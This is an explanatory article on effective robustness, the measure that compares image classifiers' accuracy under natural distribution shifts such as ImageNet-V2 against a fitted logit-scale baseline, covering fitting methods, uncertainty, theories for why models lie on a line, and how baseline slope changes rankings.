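# Effective robustness: comparing models under distribution shift against a fitted baseline

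## Why accuracy on shifted data is not enough to compare robustness

Effective robustness is a score for comparing machine-learning models on data that differ from their training data. It is a model's accuracy on such data minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model that does equally well on familiar data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced the score for image classifiers. Most of the evidence still comes from images, with some from question answering, tabular data and forecasting.

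A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on a large set of labelled examples, then measure its accuracy, the fraction of inputs it labels correctly, on a test set kept out of training. Both sets usually come from the same pool, so this accuracy estimates how well the classifier will do on similar data. In practice, people usually use classifiers on data that differ systematically from the training data, a difference called a distribution shift. For example, an image classifier may receive photographs from other cameras, countries or years, or photographs that show a familiar object from an odd angle. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on shifted test data.

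### Natural and synthetic shifts

Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if someone made it by modifying existing images to test robustness. The usual example is ImageNet-C, which consists of ordinary test photographs with added noise, blur, artificial weather and digital artefacts such as heavy compression. These corruptions come in five levels of severity, according to *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). Adversarial examples are also synthetic. An attacker computes a pixel change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The advantage of synthetic shifts is that anyone can define them exactly and apply them to any image.

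In a natural shift, the test images are unmodified but were collected differently from the training set. Nobody can specify exactly what changed, which is also true of the shifts a classifier meets in use. Researchers have mostly used effective robustness to study natural shifts, partly because they disagree about how far robustness to artificial noise or blur carries over to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues found little transfer, while Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that some training methods that help on synthetic corruptions also help on real images in unusual styles.

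### The datasets, and models that never trained on them

ImageNet, the starting point for nearly all of this work, is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million labelled training images. Several test sets reuse its classes and change the pictures:

- ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs, gathered by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible.
- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The instructions for the original dataset had told annotators to leave such images out.
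- ImageNet-Sketch contains by the count in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) over 50,000 hand-drawn sketches covering all the classes.
- ObjectNet consists of crowd-sourced photographs, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes them, with deliberate control over background, rotation and viewpoint; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
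- ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 real photographs that its makers kept because ResNet-50, a standard neural network, got them wrong, as they explain in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019).

When a shifted test set covers only some of the classes, researchers compute in-distribution accuracy on those same classes, because choosing among 200 labels is easier than choosing among 1,000.

CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Researchers have re-collected its test set too, and the best-known new version is CIFAR-10.1.

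The training collection YFCC100M holds 100 million photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, with whatever text their owners attached. Much of that text is useless, such as automatic file names and camera settings, and filtering for English titles or descriptions leaves only about 15 million images. The training collections LAION-400M and LAION-2B hold about 400 million and 2 billion captioned images from the web. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) lists the 15-million-image subset of YFCC100M and both LAION sets among the training data of the CLIP models it compares.

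CLIP made such collections important here. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One part of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Each training step uses a batch of N images and their N texts. Training raises the similarity between the two lists in each of the N matching pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairs.

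After training, CLIP can work as a zero-shot model, which means it can classify images without labelled examples of the classes. The user writes each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", the text encoder converts each phrase into a vector, and the model picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. The best version reached 76.2% on ImageNet, about the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels. ImageNet is therefore not strictly in-distribution for CLIP, but researchers still treat it that way, and "ID accuracy" for a zero-shot model usually means its accuracy on the ImageNet test set.

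### New test sets, lower scores, nearly the same order

The idea of measuring robustness against a baseline grew out of a concern about reused test sets. By 2018 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same few test sets for years, and the high scores might have reflected those particular images more than general ability. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*

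CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by roughly 75,000 keywords. The team traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and drew about 2,000 unused pictures in matching proportions. Matching the proportions mattered because a class could be weighted toward an unexpected keyword. The most common one in the airplane class, for example, was "stealth bomber". One author selected images using the original labelling instructions, and another reviewed them. Nobody ran a classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete.

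All 30 models were less accurate on the shifted data, but their ranking barely changed. VGG and ResNet networks, two widely used families, fell from about 93% to about 85%, and the best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%.

A year later Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, extended the exercise to ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points there, and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 with a wider range of models. Chance cannot account for this, because with 10,000 test images the sampling error is about one point either way. Again the order of the models was largely the same. The network in first place on the old ImageNet test set came third on the new one and the fourth came first, with identical rounded scores of 72.2%; further down, ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet stayed 64th. A straight line summarised the relation well. In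 percentages:

- on ImageNet, new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2
- on CIFAR-10, new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

Both slopes exceed 1, which was the main argument against the worry that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. If it had, later models should have gained less on new images than on old ones, but they gained more. The paper concedes that this test would miss a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new images by the same amount. Its preferred explanation for the drop in accuracy was a small, unintended distribution shift that made the new images slightly harder.

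How much harder ImageNet-V2 was than the original test set depended on how the team selected images. The team asked at least ten crowd workers whether each candidate image showed its class, and recorded the share who said yes. The standard version of ImageNet-V2 matches the original test set on that share, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower on average. When the team chose only images that at least 70% of workers had accepted, the average drop was 3.2 points. When they chose the most widely accepted images in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. All three versions have correct labels, and in each, the models lie close to a line when their accuracy is plotted against their accuracy on the original test set.

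Even the matched version of ImageNet-V2 was probably not a fair match for ImageNet. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that ten workers per image give only a noisy estimate of the share of workers who would say the image matches its label. They compare the problem to matching ordinary coins to two-headed ones by tossing each coin ten times. A few ordinary coins will land heads every time and pass. The pool of new Flickr images was less clear on average than ImageNet, so a high estimate for a new image was more often due to luck. With 40 workers per image, the average share was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

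So the size of an accuracy drop depends largely on how someone chose the images, and a drop of 11 points on ImageNet-V2 is weak evidence about any single model. Comparisons among models hold up better. Since the models lie near a common line, we can check whether a given model does better or worse on the new images than others with the same accuracy on the old ones.

### Two simple rankings that disagree

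Taori and colleagues use two imaginary models to argue for asking that question. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B is better by one point on OOD accuracy, but A is much better when judged by the size of the drop, since it loses 5 points and B loses 14.

The same disagreement occurs among real models. Hendrycks and colleagues tested several versions of ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-152 on ImageNet-R. The table gives four of their results, with error rates converted to accuracies.

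| Model | ID accuracy (ImageNet, same 200 classes) | OOD accuracy (ImageNet-R) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |

Adversarial training, which trains the model on images with worst-case pixel changes, produces the smallest drop of the four but also the lowest OOD accuracy. Its drop is small mainly because its ID accuracy is 17 points below the plain network's. In the extreme case, a program that guesses at random has no drop. DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort the training images in varied ways, look good on both the drop and OOD accuracy.

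Ranking models by OOD accuracy has a different fault. If models that do better on the old test set nearly always do better on the new one, then ID accuracy is a confounder, and the ranking mostly measures ID accuracy again. For example, ResNet-152 beats ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, but it also beats it on ImageNet, so we can't tell from these results alone whether it is more accurate on paintings and toys than its ImageNet accuracy would predict.

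Measuring the drop in accuracy would remove the confounder only if ordinary models all lost the same number of points, and on CIFAR-10 they do not. The best model in the 2019 study fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, a loss of 2.9 points, while a much older kind of classifier fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, a loss of 12.5 points. But the first lies about 1.9 points above the fitted line and the second about 1.1 points above it, so the line predicts almost all of the difference between their drops.

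### Effective robustness and relative robustness

The remedy that Taori and colleagues propose is to subtract the expected OOD accuracy. Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that a baseline curve predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. They fit the curve to ordinary ImageNet models, meaning models trained without any technique aimed at robustness. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f)).

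A model on the curve has ρ = 0, and a positive ρ is the number of percentage points by which a model's accuracy on the shifted data exceeds the accuracy predicted by the curve.

We can illustrate the arithmetic with models A and B, using the straight line for ImageNet-V2 as a stand-in for β. The line predicts 68.6% for A, so A's ρ is +6.4 points. It predicts 79.7% for B, so B's ρ is −3.7 points, but this figure is only indicative because B's 90% ID accuracy lies beyond the range of models behind the line. A model with 80% ID accuracy and no drop would have a ρ of +11.4 points, which gives an idea of what a large value is on this shift.

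The two simple rankings are special cases of the same formula. ρ ranks models by OOD accuracy if β is constant, and by the drop from ID to OOD accuracy if β(x) = x. A ranks above B whenever the baseline rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% ID accuracy, and the ImageNet-V2 line rises by much more than that. The order of two models can therefore depend on the shape of the baseline, which depends on the models and data chosen to fit it.

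A model can have a high ρ and still do poorly on shifted data. For a model with 50% ID accuracy and 45% OOD accuracy, the same line predicts 35.3% OOD accuracy, so ρ is +9.7, well above model A's. But this model is wrong on 55% of the shifted images, while an ordinary model with 80% ID accuracy would be right on about 69% of them. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, make the same point and describe the ideal model as one with both high effective robustness and high OOD accuracy.

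For anyone judging a training technique this is a practical problem, because a technique can raise ρ by making the model worse. If ID accuracy falls a long way and OOD accuracy falls a little, the model ends up further above the curve and nobody is better off. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. For a model f′ made by applying some intervention to a model f, it is

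τ(f′) = acc_ood(f′) − acc_ood(f),

the plain change in OOD accuracy. A useful intervention, they argue, should make both ρ and τ positive.

Their own experiments include a clear case of effective robustness (ρ) without relative robustness (τ). On two sets of video frames, they measured ID accuracy on one chosen frame per clip and OOD accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points on one set and +4.9 on the other, but the average τ for the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5 and −0.7. The models were more accurate on the hard frames than their ID accuracy would suggest, but less accurate on them than the networks they came from. In a milder example, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that zero-shot CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts,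 but no gain in relative robustness on ImageNet-V2.

The opposite case, a positive τ with no gain in ρ, is common and much less troubling. Any change that improves a model overall, such as a larger network, may move it up along the curve. OOD accuracy then rises by the amount the baseline predicts, and ρ stays at zero. Users still benefit, but this doesn't show that the change did anything about the shift in particular.

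A model is harder to judge when its ID accuracy improves but its OOD accuracy does not. Radford and colleagues produced one when they fitted a new final layer to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's training labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy over seven natural shifts fell slightly. Effective robustness therefore drops sharply, almost entirely because β predicts higher OOD accuracy at the new ID accuracy. Yet the change barely hurts people who use the model only on shifted images, and it considerably helps those who also classify ImageNet-like photographs. The zero-shot version is more interesting to a researcher studying what weakens the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy.

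## How the baseline curve is fitted

The baseline curve β comes from a simple regression on the accuracies of a few dozen to a few hundred models. Taori and colleagues give the original recipe in a single paragraph of an appendix, and later work mostly follows it:

1. Choose the baseline models. Taori and colleagues used 78 of the 204 models in their collection, leaving out any model with a robustness technique or with training data beyond the standard ImageNet training set.
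2. Restrict both test sets to the classes they share.
3. Compute each model's ID accuracy x and OOD accuracy y.
4. Put both on the logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)).
5. Fit the line logit(y) = w·logit(x) + b by least squares. This means choosing the w and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances from the models to the line as small as possible.
6. Transform the line back to ordinary accuracies. This gives β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b), where expit(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) reverses the logit.
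7. Subtract β(x) from the OOD accuracy of whichever model is under study. The difference is ρ.

The first step requires models of very different accuracy, because a line through a tight cluster of points could have almost any slope. Shi, Carlini and colleagues got this spread by training extra models on random fractions of the training set (*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, 2023). This only works if weak models lie on the same line as strong ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021). They trained models on 1% to 80% of the training images, tested networks after every pass through the data, and varied model size and other settings. In each case the models stayed on the line as their accuracy changed (R² = 0.99, where 1 is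 a perfect fit). Much older methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, followed the line too. The curve can still move when researchers change which models they count as ordinary.

The second step can push ID accuracies close to 100%. For example, Taori and colleagues' two sets of video frames have only 30 and 24 categories, each covering several ImageNet classes. Most of their models score about 93% to 99% on ImageNet images with those categories, compared with roughly 60% to 85% with all 1,000 classes. Their conclusions did not change when they also plotted the results using accuracy on all 1,000 classes.

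### A worked example

For example, a baseline could have w = 1 and b = −0.5. A model with accuracy x has odds x/(1 − x) of answering correctly, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4 to 1. Since the logit is the logarithm of the odds, subtracting 0.5 from it multiplies the odds by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. This baseline therefore predicts that every model's odds on the shifted data will be about 0.61 times its odds on the original data.

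| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Logit of ID accuracy | 1.386 | 2.197 |
| Predicted logit of OOD accuracy | 0.886 | 1.697 |
| Predicted OOD accuracy, β | 70.8% | 84.5% |
| Actual OOD accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Effective robustness, ρ | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

These values of w and b are close to those Andreassen and colleagues fitted for the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, which were w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896. Their curve predicts 68.8% for A and 82.3% for B, which gives scores of +6.2 and −6.3.

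### Why researchers rescale accuracies

Recht and colleagues' straight line on unscaled ImageNet-V2 percentages, used earlier in place of β, is within 0.2 points of Andreassen and colleagues' curve at 80% ID accuracy but 2.6 points below it at 90%. Both fits use essentially the same published results, so the gap comes almost entirely from the difference in scale. B's score is −6.3 against the curve and −3.7 against the line.

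A straight line fitted to unscaled accuracies can predict impossible values, below 0% or above 100%. The unscaled ImageNet line predicts a negative OOD accuracy for any model with less than about 18% ID accuracy. The unscaled CIFAR-10 line reaches zero at 43% ID accuracy, where Andreassen and colleagues' logit fit for the same shift predicts 33%. The logit avoids this problem because it maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so the prediction transforms back to a value between 0% and 100% whatever w and b are.

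The rescaled line also fits better in the accuracy range that existing models cover. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared the two fits on 66 ImageNet models. The largest error was 4.4 percentage points with unscaled accuracies and 1.0 point after rescaling. A baseline error of 4.4 points would be larger than most of the effective robustness scores that researchers report on ImageNet-V2.

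The slope w and the slope of an unscaled line measure different things. On CIFAR-10, the unscaled slope is about 1.7, while Andreassen and colleagues' w is 0.83. These values are consistent because at 90% ID accuracy their curve still rises by about 1.5 points of OOD accuracy per point of ID accuracy. It is this steep because OOD accuracy there is only about 79%, farther below 100% than ID accuracy.

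### Logit and probit

Miller and colleagues used the probit scale instead. The probit of an accuracy x is Φ⁻¹(x), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 on both the logit and probit scales, and for accuracies between about 20% and 80%, the logit is close to 1.6 times the probit. Multiplying by a constant does not change whether points lie on a line, so the two scales are nearly interchangeable in that range.

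The logit and probit scales differ more near 0% and 100%, because the logit stretches the ends more. The step from 98% to 99% is about 11 times as long as the step from 79% to 80% on the logit scale, and about 8 times as long on the probit scale. On unscaled accuracies, the two steps are equal. The choice of scale therefore matters most for test sets with ID accuracies in the high nineties, like the video categories, and for shifted sets on which models get almost everything wrong.

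Existing data barely favour one over the other. Andreassen and colleagues report these values of R²:

| Scale | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

They chose the logit, but a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 is too small to show which transform is better for other datasets. When accuracies are near 0% or 100%, it would be reasonable to compute ρ both ways and to distrust any ranking of models that differs between the two.

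A model that gets every image right, or every image wrong, has an infinite value on both scales, so no line can be fitted through it. One remedy is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, does this by computing the logit as ln((k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5)) for k successes in n attempts. Another remedy is to leave such models out. Shi and colleagues discard any of the models they trained that score below 5% accuracy on ImageNet.

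The logit transform magnifies sampling noise when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of a logit is about 0.08 at 80% accuracy and about 0.32 at 99%. Ordinary least squares gives both points equal weight, so a few noisy estimates at the edge of the range can tilt the fitted line.

Researchers fit the line on the rescaled accuracies but report ρ in percentage points, so models equally far above the line can have different values of ρ. A model 0.2 above the line on the logit scale has a ρ of +5.0 points if the baseline predicts 50% accuracy, but only +0.9 points if it predicts 95%. The highest possible ρ also shrinks as the predicted accuracy rises, and is 15.5 points for a model with B's ID accuracy in the worked example. A small ρ at high accuracy can therefore be as unusual as a large one at middling accuracy, so it is risky to compare values of ρ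 from models at very different accuracies, or from shifts of very different difficulty.

### How certain the line and the score are

A model's measured accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of images. The usual error bar is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the probabilities of getting k right answers out of n. For a 95% interval, the lower end is the true accuracy at which the model would get k or more right only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the true accuracy at which it would get k or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Miller and colleagues use 95% intervals, while Taori and colleagues use wider 99.5% intervals.

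The 95% interval is much wider on small test sets. At 75% accuracy, it is about 0.85 points either way on ImageNet-V2 and about 2.6 points either way on the smaller video set, which has 1,109 images.

The line is also uncertain because it depends on which models were available. Researchers measure this uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of baseline models at random from the old one, allowing repeats, fit a new line, and do this many times. At each ID accuracy, the middle 95% of these lines form a band around the original. Taori and colleagues fitted 1,000 such lines for each shift, and Recht and colleagues fitted 100,000 for ImageNet-V2.

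The band shows how precisely the data determine the line. Even when it is narrow, individual ordinary models often lie outside it. The method also treats the models as independent draws from a larger population, but many are closely related, such as ResNets of different depths, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the band indicates. Resampling the same models cannot show what would happen with a different kind of model.

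The uncertainty of ρ, which neither the interval nor the band gives, depends on the errors in the model's OOD accuracy, its ID accuracy, and the fitted line. We can work out the first two for model A. Around 80% ID accuracy, the baseline in the worked example rises by about 1.3 points for each point of ID accuracy, so an error in ID accuracy produces an error about 1.3 times as large in ρ. If both test sets have 10,000 images, A's score of +4.2 has a 95% margin of about 1.3 points. With 1,109 images in each, the margin is about 4.0 points and the score is barely distinguishable from zero.

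The usual measure of how well the line fits is R², the share of the variation in the models' rescaled OOD accuracies that the line accounts for. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, R² was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet-V2, 0.995 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years than the training images. Taori and colleagues found 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.83 for the larger of their two video sets, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

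A high R² doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because R² depends on the spread of the models as well as their distances from the line. Adding a few very weak models can therefore raise it without improving predictions for the strong ones. The mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual OOD accuracy in percentage points, is easier to compare with a ρ. Shi and colleagues report both measures for 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture. With CIFAR-10 accuracy as the only predictor, R² was 0.981 on CIFAR-10.2 and the mean absolute error was 2.2 points, so a ρ of +2 points would be ordinary despite the high R². Their fits improved when they added accuracy on a second reference test set as a predictor.

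### A line through the middle or along the upper edge

Least squares puts the line through the middle of the baseline models, so roughly half of them lie above it. A ρ of zero is therefore typical for a model's ID accuracy, and a small positive ρ is little evidence of robustness. Taori and colleagues report ImageNet-V2 scores for several networks that were not built to resist distribution shift. ResNet-152 scores +0.3, ResNet-50 scores −0.8, the older GoogLeNet scores +1.0, and a widened ResNet-101 scores −0.9. Andreassen and colleagues call a ρ above one point high, which is about the upper limit of the scatter among ordinary models on this shift.

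Some writers call the baseline a frontier, which suggests a line along the upper edge of the models. People who forecast the abilities of language models do fit such lines. One way is quantile regression, which fits a curve with a chosen share of the models below it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses this approach with S-shaped curves that never fall as the predictor rises. Another way is to select the leading models first and fit a line only to them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) does this in one step, with a straight line. The next step, which converts a general measure of capability into a benchmark score, uses all the models, because the forecasters expect that relationship to be the same for leading and ordinary models.

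If researchers measured effective robustness from a curve with 95% of ordinary models below it, a score of zero would mean that a model is about as good as the top 5% of ordinary models at the same ID accuracy. Nearly every ordinary model would score below zero. Suppose ordinary models are normally distributed around the middle line with a standard deviation of one point. The 95% curve is then about 1.6 points above the middle line, so a model with a ρ of +1.0 measured from the middle line would have a ρ of about −0.6 measured from the 95% curve.

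Taori and colleagues say that models with a large ρ are more robust than standard models can currently be. A baseline along the upper edge of the standard models would test that claim directly. With a line through the middle, the claim holds only if ρ is larger than the scatter of the standard models. The middle line is more practical, though, because all the baseline models help to determine it. An upper edge depends on a few models, some of which are probably there by luck, and it tends to rise as researchers add more models.

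### Why the models lie near a line

The standard theory of distribution shift doesn't predict that models will fall on a line. It gives limits of the form |acc_id − acc_ood| ≤ d, where d measures how different the two kinds of data are. As Miller and colleagues point out, such a limit only keeps models within some distance of equal accuracy on both sets, so two models with the same ID accuracy could still have very different OOD accuracies. In practice, models are often far from equal accuracy on the two sets but close to a common line.

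Recht and colleagues gave one of the first explanations, a deliberately simple one, in their 2018 paper on CIFAR-10. They imagined a test set that mixes easy and hard images, and a new test set with a larger share of hard ones. If models' accuracies on easy and hard images are linearly related, their unscaled accuracies on the two test sets fall on a straight line. They offered this as an illustration, not as the true cause.

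"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) describes a simple model that leads to the probit scale. Each image has a difficulty t, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Each model has a single skill k and gets an image right with probability Φ(k − t). Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of Φ((k − m)/√(s² + 1)), so the probit of the accuracy is (k − m)/√(s² + 1), which is a linear function of skill. Because this holds for every test set, the models lie exactly on a line when their probits on one test set are plotted against their probits on another. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, the slope is 1 and the line shifts down, much like the baseline in the worked example.

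The key assumption is that a single number describes each model, which implies that the same images are hard for all models. A model that is unusually accurate on images other models get wrong would violate this assumption and could lie off the line.

#### The Gaussian model

Miller and colleagues derive a line from assumptions about the data, without assigning difficulty to images or skill to models. There are two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input is a point in d-dimensional space, and the points of each class form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread σ in every direction. The two clouds are centred at μ and −μ. The classifiers are linear, so each one has a direction θ and classifies a point by which side of a plane perpendicular to θ it falls on.

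For such a classifier, the probit of the ID accuracy is θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖), the distance of each centre from the plane divided by the spread. The shift then changes the data in three ways:

- it rescales the centre μ by a factor α
- it moves the centre a distance κ in a random direction Δ
- it multiplies the spread by γ

The new probit works out as

probit(acc_ood) = (α/γ) · probit(acc_id) + κ·(θ·Δ)/(γσ‖θ‖).

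The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it is very small when d is large, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. With 95% probability it is no larger than about 2.7κ/(γσ√d).

The proof assumes that the classifier is independent of Δ, meaning that nothing in its training gave information about the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues show that the relationship can be far from linear if an adversary who knows the models picks Δ. They also show that a model trained on additional data containing information about Δ can end up above the line, which is one possible reason that some models with large and varied training sets have positive ρ.

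The proof also assumes that the clouds keep their shape. If the original clouds are stretched in some directions and the shift adds equal noise in all directions, the linear relationship no longer holds. Miller and colleagues tested this on real images by adding two kinds of noise to the CIFAR-10 test set. R² was 0.44 with equal noise in all directions and 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images. This is good evidence that the shape of the data matters, but the shift was artificial. Some natural shifts also have no clear line, possibly for different reasons.

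The theoretical model leaves much unexplained. The proof covers only linear classifiers and two classes, although nonlinear methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same line in simulations. The predicted line also has no intercept, so a classifier with 50% ID accuracy should have about 50% OOD accuracy. That is chance on both sets when there are two classes, but far better than chance on ImageNet, which has 1,000. For a classifier with 50% accuracy on ImageNet, Andreassen and colleagues' curve predicts only 38% on ImageNet-V2. Miller and colleagues say they were not trying to describe real images.

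#### Models that make similar mistakes

Mania and Sra start from the models' predictions and assume nothing about the shape of the data. Earlier work had found that image classifiers are right and wrong on the same images much more often than they would be if their mistakes were independent. On ImageNet, the probability that two models were both right or both wrong was about 0.25 higher than under independence.

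Their first assumption, a stronger form of this, is that the less accurate of any two models is rarely right where the more accurate one is wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

Suppose that a more accurate model gets right every image that a less accurate one does, and take three models with in-distribution accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The second model gets an extra 10% of the images right, and the third a further 10%. The gaps between the models' OOD accuracies then depend on how common these two extra groups of images are in the shifted data. If the shift changes the share of both groups by about the same factor, the two gaps will be about equal, and the three models will lie near a line.

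The second assumption is that the shift affects certain groups of images about equally. Mania and Sra define these groups by taking any three models and sorting images by which of the three get them right, leaving out images that all three get right or all three get wrong. If a group has probability p in the original data, its probability in the shifted data must stay within set limits around p. They checked 274,560 groups for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and all of them had a new probability between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008.

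Neither assumption is enough without the other, as two of their examples show:

- Three models with perfectly nested correct answers have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. With no limit on the shift, their OOD accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two.
- Three models with the same ID accuracies make mistakes independently. Even with a shift as mild as ImageNet-V2, their OOD accuracies could be 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points below the line.

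If the models' answers are nested, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points off the line under the mild shift. Real models are only approximately nested, and allowing exceptions on up to 5% of images raises the limit to 8.4 points. Moving the line to split the error among the three models halves that limit to 4.2 points.

These limits are still loose. They explain why models with similar predictions should lie roughly on a line, but the models lie within one point of the rescaled line, and most of the interesting scores on ImageNet-V2 are no more than a point or two. Mania and Sra also find nothing special about the probit scale. A line with two straight segments, fitted to the unscaled accuracies, fits the 66 models almost as well, with an R² of 0.997 against 0.998. They suggest that the good probit fit may be a lucky result of the models lying close to the limits their theory allows.

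Mania and Sra's account can be tested, because it implies that a model with high effective robustness should either get different images right from other models, or do well on a group of images that is much more common in the shifted data. They guessed that CLIP's predictions were unlike those of earlier models. Andreassen and colleagues later found that other effectively robust models, which had trained on a large dataset before ImageNet or CIFAR-10, made predictions very unlike those of standard models. These models correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the collection got wrong. Nobody has yet explained why standard models resemble each other so closely. Mania and Sra mention shared training data and similar designs as possible reasons, but test neither.

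## How the choice of baseline models changes the ranking

The baseline models affect a score only through the slope w and intercept b of the line fitted to them. Of these, the slope has nearly all the effect on which of two models ranks higher.

### The slope decides the order

Let X and Y be a model's ID and OOD accuracy on the logit scale. Its residual, the vertical distance from the line on that scale, is r = Y − (wX + b). For two models C and D, the residuals differ by

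r_C − r_D = (Y_C − Y_D) − w(X_C − X_D).

The intercept cancels. Raising or lowering the whole line changes both residuals by the same amount, so it cannot change which one is larger. Changing the slope can, and the two residuals are equal when w is

w* = (Y_C − Y_D)/(X_C − X_D).

The ranking of two models depends on whether the baseline is steeper or flatter than the straight line through them on the plot. The model with the lower ID accuracy ranks higher if the baseline is steeper, and the model with the higher ID accuracy ranks higher if it is flatter.

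Suppose model C has 70% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy, and model D has 80% and 70%. Both lose ten points, so they tie on accuracy drop. On the logit scale, they differ by 0.539 in ID accuracy and 0.442 in OOD accuracy, so w* is about 0.82. The table scores them against two baselines, one on each side of that value.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| OOD accuracy | 60% | 70% |
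| Predicted OOD accuracy with w = 1, b = −0.5 | 58.6% | 70.8% |
| Effective robustness, ρ | +1.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Predicted OOD accuracy with w = 0.7, b = −0.2 | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| Effective robustness, ρ | +0.3 points | +1.6 points |

C is more robust than D when measured against the steeper baseline, but less robust against the flatter one. The two baselines are close, crossing at 73% ID accuracy and staying within 2.5 points of each other from 70% to 80%. Slopes of this size occur in practice. C would rank first with Andreassen and colleagues' slope for ImageNet-V2 (0.92) and would almost tie with D with their slope for CIFAR-10.1 (0.83).

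Many pairs are much less sensitive to the choice of baseline. The table below gives w* for models A and B, for C and D, and for the ResNets that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on ImageNet-R. In each row, the model with the lower ID accuracy ranks first if the baseline's slope is greater than w*.

| Lower ID accuracy | Higher ID accuracy | w* |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Model B | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 0.15 |
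| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.48 |
| Model C | Model D | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 1.36 |

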